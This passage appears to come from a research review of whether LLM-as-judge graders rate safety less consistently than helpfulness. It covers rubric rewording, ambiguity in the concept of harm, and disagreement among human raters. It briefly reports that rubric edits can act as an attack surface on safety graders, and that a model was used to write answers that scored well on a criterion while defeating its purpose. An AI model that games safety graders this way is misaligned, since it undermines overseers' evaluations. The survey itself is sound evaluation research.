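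Other changes were plainly mistakes. In one case, the answer to a question about a loan applicant in Nairobi was a single sentence predicting a credit score between 700 and 750. Gemini called the English version safe but called the Hindi version unsafe for lacking warnings, although neither version had any. A human annotator agreed with the Hindi verdict. More generally, Vishnubhotla and colleagues noticed that Gemini was better at recognizing appropriate content than at detecting missing content. If that is common, judgments may be less stable under a safety rule that requires a warning than under one that bans a type of content.

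On violence, alpha between graders for cultural sensitivity was between −0.04 and 0.03, far below the figures for safety, so safety was not always the least consistent criterion. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest that graders agree more when a criterion depends on something explicit in the text, such as a refusal or an explanation, and less when it needs more interpretation. They put safety in the second group, along with helpfulness when the answer gives advice. On this view, how consistent a criterion looks depends largely on the answers being graded.

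### Clinicians and essay scores

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, by Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), also covers safety and helpfulness on the same answers, with one five-point scale for both. Four model graders and three experts with psychiatric training scored replies to 1,000 messages from people seeking mental health support. Each message had ten replies, one from a person and nine from language models. The model graders were reliable on guidance and informativeness, but less so on safety and relevance. They also gave higher scores than the experts.

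This only loosely supports a gap between safety and some kinds of usefulness. The study uses "helpfulness" to mean reducing distress, while guidance and informativeness are closer to what the word usually means for a chatbot. The reliability figures also compare each system's average score over all the conversations, so they show whether graders and experts would rank the systems alike but give little evidence about whether they would agree on a single reply.

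Such figures have a problem similar to the base-rate problem. Reliability here is roughly the variance between systems divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. Suppose the error variance is 0.01 for both dimensions, while the variance between systems is 0.09 for guidance and 0.01 for safety. Reliability is then 0.90 for guidance and 0.50 for safety, even though the graders are equally precise on both. If the nine models were all about equally safe, the safety grades would look unreliable for this reason alone.

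A small test at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, suggests the opposite. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) reformatted, paraphrased, lengthened and shortened answers without changing the rubrics. Their four graders were robust on two safety benchmarks but more fragile when scoring school essays. Dev and colleagues think this is probably because the safety benchmarks mostly asked for yes/no verdicts, while the essays were scored from 1 to 6. The test used only about ten original answers per benchmark, so it can't establish much, but it shows that the choice of scale can make safety judgments look more robust.

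### When the rubric changes

None of these studies reworded a rubric. Others did, but usually for only one of the two dimensions.

For helpfulness, the most detailed results come from Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*. They made three small changes to grading prompts: typos in five prominent words, three extra line breaks, and synonyms for five verbs or adjectives. They then fitted a relative of the Rasch model in which discrimination can vary:

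ln(*P*(score of *k* or more) / *P*(score below *k*)) = *A* × (*Q* − *B*ₖ)

*Q* is the quality of the answer and stays the same under every version of the prompt. Each version has its own discrimination, *A*, and its own thresholds, *B*ₖ.

To measure the effect of the changes, Choi and colleagues grouped the answers by the score they received and calculated how much *Q* varied within each group. They averaged this over the groups for each of the four versions of the prompt, then divided the standard deviation of these averages by their mean. For example, a standard deviation of 0.03 and a mean of 0.20 give a result of 0.15. They treat a result below 0.10 as acceptable.

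On HelpSteer-2, a dataset of chatbot answers rated on five-point scales, the results for helpfulness ranged from 0.03 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.37 for the larger of two Qwen3 models. Of the seven graders, only Gemini and GPT-4o (0.08) met the limit, so instability is not confined to safety judgments. Results can also differ widely between dimensions for the same grader. Gemini had the best result for helpfulness, but its result for the complexity of the same answers was 1.08.

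More detailed instructions often helped. In a separate test of conversation quality, where lower results were better, GPT-4o's result for how engaging a reply was fell from 0.52 to 0.16 with a more detailed prompt, and to 0.06 when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning. But Llama 4 Scout's result for naturalness got worse with the more detailed prompt, rising from 0.33 to 0.44.

The measure can miss widespread changes in scores. A rewording could make a grader stricter with every answer but leave the groups about as tight as before, which would have little effect on the result. Choi and colleagues also included no criterion for harm. Their figures can't be compared with flip rates for safety, such as those of Weng and colleagues, to see which dimension is more fragile.

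A benchmark of reworded grading instructions allows a rougher but more direct comparison. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 graders two wordings of the same instruction and subtracted each grader's disagreement with itself on identical prompts. This is the same quantity as the excess flips in Weng and colleagues' study of safety policies:

| Task | Excess flips from rewording |
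|---|---|
| Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Judging whether a statement is correct | 5.7 points |
| Choosing the better of two chatbot answers | 4.5 points |
| Choosing the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 points |
| Judging the safety of an AI agent's actions (Weng and colleagues) | 1.1 to 7.6 points |

The range for safety covers the four small graders in Weng and colleagues' main test, which average about 4 points. A larger grader, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no excess flips. Of these tasks, choosing the better chatbot answer is the closest to helpfulness, and safety looks about as stable on these figures. Coherence was the outlier, and it remained the least stable of the four tasks in *JudgeSense* even after the researchers collapsed its five-point scale to two labels.

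The comparison is weak evidence because the two studies differ in almost every other way. Weng and colleagues reworded a full policy, while the *JudgeSense* instructions were only a sentence or two long. Half of the agent records in Weng and colleagues' main benchmark were deliberately ambiguous, which probably raised the number of flips. People had checked that Weng and colleagues' rewordings kept the policy's meaning, but the *JudgeSense* rewordings had no independent check. In a smaller test of general quality, Yagubyan found that two equivalent prompts led to different majority choices in 5 of 20 cases.

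A single rubric may also poorly represent safety or helpfulness as a whole. When Weng and colleagues repeated their test with a second safety policy, the excess flips ranged from 0.5 to 6.1 points. GPT-5.4-mini, the most stable of the small graders under the first policy, was the least stable under the second. A study that reworded one safety rubric and one helpfulness rubric could find a gap that would disappear with a different pair.

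*Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) changed the rubrics for both harmlessness and helpfulness, with edits that were not neutral rewordings. Agreement with human labels fell by up to 27.9 points on harmlessness and 9.5 on helpfulness, but by only 7.1 on the second pair of harmlessness datasets.

### Which claim the data support

No published study appears to have graded the same answers for safety and helpfulness under several neutral rewordings of both rubrics. The rewordings Zhang tested, for example, concerned only harm. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes much of the method such a study would need, though for grading in general, in which the checklist and the answers stay fixed and only the scoring instruction is paraphrased. It also finds that three phrasings are too few to estimate precisely how much the wording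 matters.

The claim that rewording a rubric disturbs safety verdicts more than helpfulness verdicts remains untested. The data support a weaker claim, that model graders agree less about safety than about helpfulness on some kinds of answer. The gap is clearest for advice in regulated fields, where it appears in both raw and corrected agreement but comes mostly from Haiku. Within a single grader, there is evidence of a gap only for translated answers, and it is most convincing on violence, where helpfulness was unusually easy to judge.

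## Ambiguity in the concept of harm

If rewording a rubric does disturb safety verdicts more than helpfulness verdicts, an obvious possible cause is that the word "harmful" is too unclear for any grader to apply consistently. The fragility would then be intrinsic to the concept rather than a result of how a particular rubric describes it. But people use "ambiguous" for at least four different problems, and a rubric writer can fix some of them.

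### Four problems under one name

Two hard cases help separate these problems. In one, a user asks for a chapter of a recent novel, and the chatbot retells it scene by scene in its own words but keeps some of the author's sentences. In the other, from a study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, the answer gives a loan applicant's predicted credit score as 700 to 750, without any warning.

Some words have a single meaning but no sharp boundary. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) gives the example of "tall", which clearly refers to height although no particular height makes a person tall. The retold chapter is a similar borderline case. One borrowed sentence is surely acceptable and a hundred are not, but there is no natural cutoff in between. A rubric can set a somewhat arbitrary cutoff that a grader can apply, such as 50 consecutive words from the original. The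 credit estimate isn't borderline in this way, because it plainly contains no warning.

The credit estimate is hard to judge because "harmful" can refer to several properties. Gur-Arieh and colleagues mention physical, emotional and reputational harm. A safety rubric may also combine how bad an outcome would be, how likely it is, whether the answer breaks the law and whether it offends anyone. The credit estimate isn't offensive, but a wrong figure could lead a lender to reject an applicant. The retold chapter may break copyright law without putting anyone in danger. A grader looking for illegality might therefore fail the chapter and pass the estimate, while one looking for serious consequences might do the opposite. Rubric writers can address this by specifying which property counts or by having the grader assess each one separately.

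Other cases depend on facts that the grader doesn't have. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan et al., 2024) gives the example of judging whether the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may recognize a friendly name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, while a Dutch reader may think of a slur from the Second World War. Likewise, retelling the chapter is harmless if the user wrote the novel, and the credit estimate matters more if the user is a lender about to make a decision than if they are only curious. To settle these cases, the grader needs the missing facts or a rule about what to assume without them, and a sharper definition of harm wouldn't be enough.

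People can also disagree about values even when they agree on the facts and the meaning of every word. One person might object to a chatbot judging a stranger's creditworthiness at all, however prominent the warning, while another might think it patronizing to withhold the estimate. A rubric writer can choose a side, but the disagreement will remain, so of the four problems this one is the closest to a permanent feature of the concept of harm.

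### From ambiguity to unstable verdicts

The argument that ambiguity makes safety verdicts fragile runs as follows:

1. "Harmful" is more ambiguous than "helpful".
2. Where a rubric is ambiguous, the grader has to fill the gap itself.
3. The wording of the rubric influences how the grader fills it.
4. Therefore, rewording a rubric changes safety verdicts more than helpfulness verdicts.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, provide a model that makes this more precise. They call an item indeterminate if a rater could reasonably give it more than one rating. Graders usually have to choose a single rating, which hides the indeterminacy. The alternative is to let them select every rating that seems reasonable, which for a safety verdict means "safe", "unsafe" or both. When a grader that would have selected both has to choose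 one, something must break the tie. For yes/no verdicts, the model reduces to:

share marked unsafe = share where only "unsafe" is reasonable + (share where both are reasonable × tie-break rate)

The tie-break rate is how often the grader chooses "unsafe" when both verdicts are reasonable. Suppose that only "unsafe" is reasonable for 10% of answers and both verdicts are reasonable for another 30%. With a tie-break rate of 20%, the grader marks 16% of answers unsafe. If a rewording raises the tie-break rate to 80%, the grader marks 34% unsafe, even though it still treats the same verdicts as reasonable.

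Now suppose that both verdicts are also reasonable for 30% of the same answers on helpfulness, but the rewording moves the tie-break rate only from 50% to 60%. The share of helpful verdicts then changes by 3 points, compared with 18 for safety, even though the two dimensions are equally ambiguous. Ambiguity only limits how far tie-breaking can move the verdicts, so the argument must also assume that wording influences tie-breaks on safety at least about as strongly as on helpfulness.

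### Is helpfulness any clearer?

Harm is arguably a more ambiguous concept than helpfulness. A grader can judge helpfulness by checking whether the answer did what the user wanted, using the request as a reference point. Harm can affect anyone, including people not mentioned in the conversation, and it often depends on events that may not happen.

One objection is that helpfulness is just as vague as harm. Guerdan and colleagues (2025) list helpfulness, along with harmfulness, toxicity and relevance, among the properties that rarely have a single correct rating. They also found plenty of indeterminacy in ratings of the fluency of news summaries, which has nothing to do with harm. When a grader rated a summary negatively, the estimated chance that the same grader would also have accepted the positive rating ranged from 10% to 53% across graders.

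Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, give an example closer to ordinary helpfulness. A rubric asks for an answer that is "helpful, factual, and clear", and a grader gives a high score to a fluent reply that promises customers 60 days to return electronics, although the shop's policy allows 30. The example is illustrative, not a measured result, and the grader's mistake is partly a failure to check a fact. Their stronger evidence comes from paraphrasing criteria from six sources, most of which had derived them from people's preferences between chatbot answers, and comparing the scores before and after. Even for the most stable source, the average rank correlation was only 0.70, where 1 means the answers stayed in the same order. Rewording can therefore change judgments of general quality too.

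Graders can also disagree about principles for doing good. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe an experiment by He and others in which several models applied the written principles that Anthropic uses in training. In 85% of scenarios, the models disagreed about what counted as benefiting humanity. That question is much broader than whether an answer helped a user, so the result shows only that positive concepts can be very unclear.

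*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, groups safety with factuality and instruction following as criteria that developers can keep throughout a long training run, while they may need to update more detailed checklists as the model improves. But a criterion can remain relevant for years even if graders apply it inconsistently.

Harm is plausibly more ambiguous than helpfulness, but this is unproven. Researchers could test it by asking graders to select every verdict they find reasonable for the same answers, once for safety (safe or unsafe) and once for helpfulness (helpful or unhelpful), and comparing how often they select both verdicts.

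### How graders fill the gaps

There is stronger evidence that graders fill gaps themselves. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read Gemini's comments on English and Hindi versions of the same advice and found that it interpreted "explanation" inconsistently, sometimes as the chatbot's reasoning and sometimes as supporting evidence. It also treated cultural sensitivity as either the mere presence of cultural references or the absence of stereotypes. In several cases, it described a safety problem in its comments on helpfulness or warnings but still marked the answer safe.

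Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the general pattern "ambiguity collapse". When a term has several legitimate meanings, a model picks one, usually without showing that it made a choice. They argue that models tend to do this because their training rewards answers that seem helpful and decisive.

However, a grader that has to settle on a meaning of harm can still give stable verdicts. GPT-4o-mini, which passed all the advice in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study, evidently filled any gaps it found the same way each time, while Claude Haiku 4.5 filled them differently. Ambiguity can therefore explain why two graders disagree even if each is consistent. It can explain why one grader changes its verdicts after a rewording only if the wording affects how the grader resolves the ambiguity.

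### Twelve prompts with one definition of harm

The most direct evidence on this point is Zhang's experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged six models' replies to the HarmBench requests. Zhang wrote twelve grading prompts, three for each combination of judgment type (claim-by-claim or overall) and persona (safety expert or none). All twelve defined a harmful reply as one containing specific, actionable information that enables the behavior in the request. Refusals, redirections and general information counted as not harmful. Zhang discarded 4.6% of the about 28,800 verdicts because the grader's output was malformed.

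The differences between versions look trivial. For an overall judgment without a persona, the opening instructions were:

- "Evaluate AI model responses for harmful content using a structured rubric."
- "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation."
- "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric."

The harmful rates for DeepSeek V3 under these prompts were 31.8%, 20.3% and 37.5%. The table shows the lowest and highest rates for each model across all twelve prompts, with the difference in percentage points and in logits:

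| Model judged | Lowest | Highest | Points | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 18.6 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 17.1 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 13.8 | 1.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 4.2 | not finite |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 | 0.5 |

DeepSeek V3 had the largest swing in percentage points, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 had larger swings in logits because their rates started lower. MiniMax M2 looks stable in percentage points, but a rate of zero has no finite logit.

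Small changes in phrasing mattered more than the deliberate differences between prompts. The average swing was 13.4 points across all twelve prompts and 10.8 points between versions of the same type of prompt. Switching between claim-by-claim and overall judgment changed the average harmful rate by about 3 points, and adding or removing the persona changed it by 1.5.

The changes also had a clear direction, with the third version producing the highest harmful rate in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and prompt type and tying for the highest in two more. Zhang suggests that phrases such as "seasoned content safety specialist" may make the grader stricter, but that phrase can't fully explain the pattern because the third version was also stricter in prompts without a persona.

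A change in the tie-break rate would shift verdicts in a consistent direction. If only tie-breaking changed, both verdicts must have been reasonable by the grader's standard for at least 24% of DeepSeek V3's replies. But the wording might instead have changed which verdicts met that standard. Researchers could test this by asking the grader to select every reasonable verdict under each wording. If those selections stayed the same while the single verdicts changed, ambiguity would be a good explanation. If the selections changed too, the rewording would have altered the grader's standard.

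### Mostly a copyright problem

Most of the movement in Zhang's experiment came from one kind of request:

| Category | Requests | Average harmful rate | Swing in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 100 | 17.5% | 39.6 |
| Misinformation | 65 | 7.3% | 5.4 |
| Chemical and biological | 56 | 5.5% | 4.3 |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 15.0% | 3.5 |
| Illegal activities | 65 | 3.4% | 3.1 |
| General harm | 22 | 0.8% | 1.6 |
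| Harassment | 25 | 0.0% | 0.0 |

Copyright accounts for a quarter of the requests, so a 39.6-point swing in that category moves the overall harmful rate by about 10 points. Averaged over the six models, the overall rate ranged from 5.7% to 17.6%, a difference of about 12 points, so roughly four-fifths of the difference came from copyright. This share is approximate because the category averages imply an overall rate of 9.4%, while the models' rates average 12.2%.

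Zhang thinks copyright verdicts moved so much because people can reasonably disagree about whether a reply such as a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. A simpler explanation is that the shared definition doesn't fit these requests. Under that definition, a reply is harmful if it contains actionable information that enables the harmful behavior. This makes sense for instructions to build a weapon, but a reply that copies out a protected chapter is itself the harmful behavior. The grader has to work out how the definition applies, and different wordings may push it toward different answers. A separate rule for copyright might remove much of the instability without making the general concept of harm any clearer.

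The low figures for other categories are only partly reassuring. The grader never judged a harassment reply harmful, so there was no harmful rate to move. In other categories the rates were so low that a change of a few points could be a large shift in logits. For example, a rise from 2% to 5.1% would be a shift of about 1 logit, matching the swing for illegal activities.

Cybercrime is the most informative exception. Its average harmful rate was nearly as high as copyright's, but it varied by only 3.5 percentage points across the twelve prompts. A rise from 13.3% to 16.8%, for example, would be about 0.3 logits. Unless many opposite flips canceled out, the grader applied the definition to cybercrime quite steadily, which is hard to explain if the general concept of harm is what makes safety verdicts unstable.

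The experiment has limits beyond lacking human labels and a helpfulness rubric. Weng and colleagues had annotators check that the wordings were equivalent, but Zhang reports no such check. Zhang tested whether the malformed verdicts could have distorted the results, but the baseline figures in that test seem to come from a supplementary experiment with three graders.

That supplementary experiment can't separate the effect of the grader from the effect of the prompt wording either. GLM-5 flagged 14.2% of replies as harmful, compared with 7.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 8.6% for MiniMax M2. But GLM-5 received only the third version of each prompt. Those versions also made Claude stricter in the main experiment, where it flagged an average of 17.0% of replies under them and 9.7% under the others.

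### Would a more precise rubric help?

More detailed descriptors made human examiners more reliable, so they may help model graders too. The best test would be to reword precise and deliberately vague versions of both the safety and helpfulness rubrics. If vagueness makes safety verdicts fragile, they should be only slightly more fragile than helpfulness verdicts with the precise rubrics but much more fragile with the vague ones, provided that the vague safety rubric is vaguer than the vague helpfulness rubric.

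*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides part of what such a test needs. A model introduced known faults, such as subjective language, at different levels of severity into 60 rubrics that experts had written for professional and computing tasks. A simple classifier used 17 measurements of each rubric to identify which of eight faults it contained and was right 75% of the time, compared with 56.7% for a language model that read the rubrics and named the fault directly. The classifier often confused subjective language with requirements that a grader can't verify. The study examined rubrics, not verdicts on answers, so its results don't show whether vagueness makes verdicts less stable.

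*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* makes rubrics more definite by fixing one interpretation in advance. A model turns the rubric into a checklist, and the grader uses the same checklist for every text. The grader marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites evidence from the text. A final step uses 200 human-scored examples to match the scores to the human scale. With GPT-4o grading essays, chance-corrected agreement with people was 0.71, compared with 0.44 when the grader applied the original rubric. The scores also changed less when the researchers reworded the rubric.

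The method makes judgments more stable by reusing one checklist, but it doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because the model might write a different checklist if asked again. The tests covered essays, summaries and descriptions of data, so it is not yet known whether the method works as well for safety.

Tests of safety rubrics for AI agents are somewhat encouraging. *RUBAS* (2026), a paper on training agents for safety, compared rubrics written by different models with human-revised versions. The scores followed broadly similar patterns, especially for the safety of the agents' replies and tool use. But the model-written rubrics usually gave higher scores, and the revisions tightened rules that were too broad or underspecified. Loose rules may therefore have made grading more lenient without much changing which kinds of cases scored well.

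### Training a grader to follow different rubrics

Training is another possible remedy. In *Reliable to Expressive* (2026), Lim, Choi and Kim trained a safety grader with 12 billion parameters, first on a fixed rubric and then on increasingly varied rubrics generated for individual examples. On one set of human-labeled answers, its accuracy ranged only from 94.12% to 94.88% across three different rubrics. It was more accurate and more stable than general-purpose models and specialized safety graders with up to 30 billion parameters.

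The order of training mattered. A grader trained only on the fixed rubric had a spread of 1.44 points. Mixing the varied rubrics into training from the start widened it to 3.60 points, so exposure to different wordings wasn't enough to make the grader stable.

Similar accuracy with two rubrics doesn't guarantee the same verdicts, however. The grader was wrong on 5.88% of answers with one rubric and 5.12% with the other. Its verdicts could differ on as few as 0.76% of answers if the mistakes overlapped as much as possible, or as many as 11% if they didn't overlap at all.

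Using the same labels for all three rubrics creates a further problem. One rubric resembled HarmBench's, another resembled that of the safety classifier ShieldGemma, and the third was specific to a particular field. If they set different standards, a grader that followed each faithfully should sometimes change its verdict, and scoring against a single set of labels would count some of those correct changes as errors. A grader could do well on this test by learning the standard behind the labels and paying little attention to the rubric. To rule this out, Lim and colleagues would need to change the policy too, as Weng and colleagues did.

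Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that safety verdicts must be unstable. If better training or a better rubric makes them as stable as helpfulness verdicts under otherwise equal conditions, then they are not inherently fragile. No one has yet made that comparison, because Lim and colleagues measured only safety.

### Precise about what?

A precise rubric, though, may be stable because it measures something narrower than harm. In the 2024 paper, Guerdan and colleagues imagine a rule that labels a comment derogatory whenever it contains a word from a fixed list. Every comment then has a definite label, but the labels will mislead if the list is poor. Similarly, a rubric could fail every credit estimate that lacks a disclaimer. Graders would apply it consistently, but they would pass a reckless estimate with a standard disclaimer and fail a careful estimate that lacks one.

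*SoK* (2026), a study of how to grade legal answers, makes the same point about model-written rubrics. A bad rubric can impose the same mistake on every answer, making the grades consistent but wrong. Expert rubrics can have this fault too. Aich and colleagues found that 10 of 48 tended to give more weight to criteria that an expert panel considered less essential, although the panel was simulated by a language model.

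The objection also has a mathematical version. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites a proof that for any finite, fixed list of criteria, there is some true goal that has no correlation with the resulting scores. That goal may be nothing like what people mean by harm, but the proof does show that adding criteria can't guarantee a valid rubric for every purpose.

Stability and validity can also change separately. Roy and colleagues had a model write answers that would score well on a criterion while violating its purpose. They then revised the criteria, for example by adding clauses about what not to reward. The share of these attempts that succeeded fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, but agreement between graders hardly changed (Krippendorff's alpha went from 0.531 to 0.519).

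Gur-Arieh and colleagues go further and object to refining rules until graders agree. They argue that if reasonable people interpret "harmful" differently, disagreement between graders is useful information, and agreement may hide that someone chose one interpretation for everyone. This is a good reason for developers to explain their choices, but it concerns whether a standard is legitimate, not whether a grader can apply it consistently.

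Making safety rubrics more precise may not cure fragility. If every stable safety rubric leaves out the difficult parts of harm, judgments about those parts may still be fragile. Helpfulness rubrics have the same problem. A checklist could check whether an answer addresses every part of a question but miss whether it was useful to the person who asked. A fair comparison would therefore use safety and helpfulness rubrics that cover their concepts about equally well, perhaps as judged by experts who compare the rubrics' verdicts with their own.

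Developers can also give raters a "maybe" option. In the 2025 paper, Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding one, with instructions to choose it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. They prove that without this option, developers can't tell from single ratings how often raters would have accepted more than one answer.

Allowing for more than one reasonable rating can change which grader looks best. Among eight models rating toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first and Mistral Small came seventh when the researchers compared single ratings. When they allowed for more than one, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's. The researchers had to assume how often people would have accepted a second rating, because the original data contained only single ratings.

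Adding a "maybe" option to a safety benchmark would give a range instead of a single harmful rate. The lower figure would count only replies for which "unsafe" was the only reasonable verdict, and the higher figure would add those marked "maybe". A rewording that affected only how the grader broke ties would then change neither figure.

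## Disagreement about harm among human raters

People disagree about which answers are harmful, and developers use people's labels both to train graders and to check them. This disagreement can't explain why graders might be less stable on safety than on helpfulness if people are just as divided about helpfulness. Two people can also disagree about every answer even though each would give the same verdicts again next week, so disagreement among people can make a grader's verdicts change only if it somehow affects the individual grader.

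### Do people agree less about harm?

During the first two weeks of work on *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of answers with safety labels, crowdworkers judged whether each answer was safe and ranked answers for helpfulness and harmlessness in a single step. They disagreed so much about harmlessness in particular that a large part of the rankings was unusable. However, the team considered a ranking meaningful only if the safety labels were right, so a disagreement about safety probably made more data unusable than a disagreement about helpfulness would have.

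Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *PKU-SAFERLHF*, describe a sibling dataset that compares the same pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. In their experience, people labeled inconsistently even after extensive training, so they had GPT-4 label each answer first and explain its reasoning to the annotators. Agreement between GPT-4, the crowdworkers, the quality inspectors, the project manager and the researchers then ranged from 82% to 88%. These figures don't separate harm from helpfulness. The procedure probably also raised them, because annotators who read the same suggestion before judging tend to agree, and the project sent back any batch in which GPT-4 approved less than 80% of a sample.

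The guidelines may also have made helpfulness look easier to agree on. They ranked the parts of helpfulness, with accuracy first, and required annotators to withdraw questions that came down to personal preference, such as which of two pieces of creative writing was better. Those are among the questions people would disagree about most.

Other projects report figures for one dimension at a time. For *SHARD* (2026), a paper on training models to be both safe and helpful, three crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers or called a tie. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators rated the harmfulness of borderline user requests that a strong safety classifier had misjudged. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated the harmfulness of chatbots' answers on a five-point scale.

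| Source | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *SHARD* | Which answer is more helpful | kappa 0.48 |
| *Paved with True Intents* | Harm in borderline requests, as a yes/no label | kappa 0.55 |
| *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* | Harm in all the answers | alpha 0.80 |
| | Harm in GPT-4o's answers | alpha 0.82 |
| | Harm in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers | alpha 0.53 |

The only figure for helpfulness is the lowest, but the tasks are too different for that to mean much. The last two rows are more informative, because the same 17 people rated both chatbots on the same scale. Their agreement about harm depended heavily on which chatbot's answers they were reading. If Claude's answers were nearly all harmless, that alone would lower alpha.

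Measured agreement also depends on the choice of statistic. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports a high AC2 and a low alpha for the same ratings of harm. AC2, which extends Gwet's AC1 to graded scales, gives partial credit for near misses, and most of the disagreements were between neighboring scores.

People clearly can agree well about harm, and none of these figures shows that they generally agree about it less than about helpfulness.

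### Strictness and content

The clearest view of what people disagree about comes from DICES, a public set of 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke Google's LaMDA chatbot into saying something unsafe. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) reports that each conversation has at most five turns, and that raters judged the chatbot's last reply on 16 criteria in five categories, such as harmful content and unfair bias. More than 100 people of different genders and ethnicities each rated every conversation. Most datasets have only a few raters per answer, which makes it hard to tell whether an answer is divisive or its raters happened to be unrepresentative.

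Niu, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, fitted a many-facet Rasch model to part of this data, covering five randomly chosen raters, 100 conversations and six questions. Each question asked whether a reply had a particular kind of problem, and raters answered "no", "unsure" or "yes". The raters most and least ready to flag a problem were 2.49 logits apart. If the only answers had been yes and no, a reply with a 10% chance of being flagged by the least ready rater would have had a 57% chance of being flagged by the most ready. A larger sample of raters would probably have had a wider range.

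The raters differed in strictness, but they also ranked the conversations differently from safe to unsafe. The pair furthest apart in strictness had the highest average correlation, 0.37, and the lowest was 0.23. These correlations are all weak, so correcting for strictness would not remove most of the disagreement.

Agreement also varied widely between the six questions. Niu and colleagues measured it with the intraclass correlation (ICC), roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between conversations. The ICC averaged 0.24, but was 0.62 for whether the chatbot had expressed a political affiliation and only 0.03 for whether it had broken policy guidelines. Political affiliation was one of the two problems that raters were most reluctant to flag, so rarity doesn't explain the difference.

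A likelier explanation is that a statement of political allegiance is easy to spot in the text, while raters can recognize a breach of policy only if they know the policy. Wang and colleagues point out that company policies may rest on background that crowdworkers don't have. So disagreement on the most divisive of the six questions may come more from missing information than from the concept of harm.

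Averaging over more raters makes the result more dependable. If *r* is the ICC for a single rater, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *n* raters:

reliability = *n* × *r* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If the published ICCs describe single raters, reaching a reliability of 0.80 would require three raters for political affiliation, 13 for a question with the average ICC, and 156 for policy guidelines. These figures are rough because they come from only five people, but they suggest that three annotators per answer, a common arrangement, may be enough for some safety questions and far too few for others.

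*Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) compared GPT-4's safety ratings of all 350 DICES conversations with those of the majority of human raters. GPT-4 rated 27 conversations safe that most raters considered unsafe. In 17 of these, the user had asked for medical, legal, financial or personal advice and received a bland reply, such as a recommendation of "open and honest communication" in a relationship. GPT-4 rated another 21 conversations unsafe when most raters did not, usually because the chatbot had made a biased remark or failed to condemn one by the user.

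The human raters were stricter than GPT-4 about advice, but GPT-4 was stricter about bias. Model graders also disagreed about advice in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study, where Claude Haiku 4.5 failed most of the advice and the other graders passed nearly all of it. The DICES raters' judgments were apparently closer to Haiku's.

Demographic differences account for some of the disagreement among raters. Movva and colleagues cite earlier work on DICES in which white men were more likely to call conversations safe, while Latino and multiracial raters flagged more of them. *Nuanced Safety in Generative AI* (2025) adds that groups may use a harm severity scale differently, so the same score from two people may not mean the same thing. But when Movva and colleagues measured how closely each rater's verdicts tracked GPT-4's, raters within a group often varied as much as the whole pool. Race and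 gender are therefore weak predictors of how closely a rater will agree with a model.

### When people disagree with themselves

Niu and colleagues conclude from infit values of 0.89 to 1.16 that each of their five raters was internally consistent. These values are weaker evidence of consistency than they seem, because the Rasch model predicts considerable variation in a rater's answers. A rater with a 57% chance of flagging a reply could easily give the opposite answer the next day without affecting the fit. Researchers would have to ask raters to judge the same replies again to find out whether they repeat their verdicts.

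Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used two existing datasets. In one, PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers to safety-related and ordinary questions, and some scored the same answer more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a person's scores for the same answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

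The researchers sorted the cases by probable cause. In 25, they judged that the rater had no real opinion and gave a number because the task required one. In 14, the rater seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot and could reasonably have formed a different one. For example, one rater gave the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model an 87 and then a 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like careless reading, and only one seemed to reflect a real but unsettled view.

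The other dataset, PluriHarms, concerns harm directly, with raters scoring requests for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests in it with the same meaning but different wording. When one person scored both requests in a pair, the scores were more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in more technical language.

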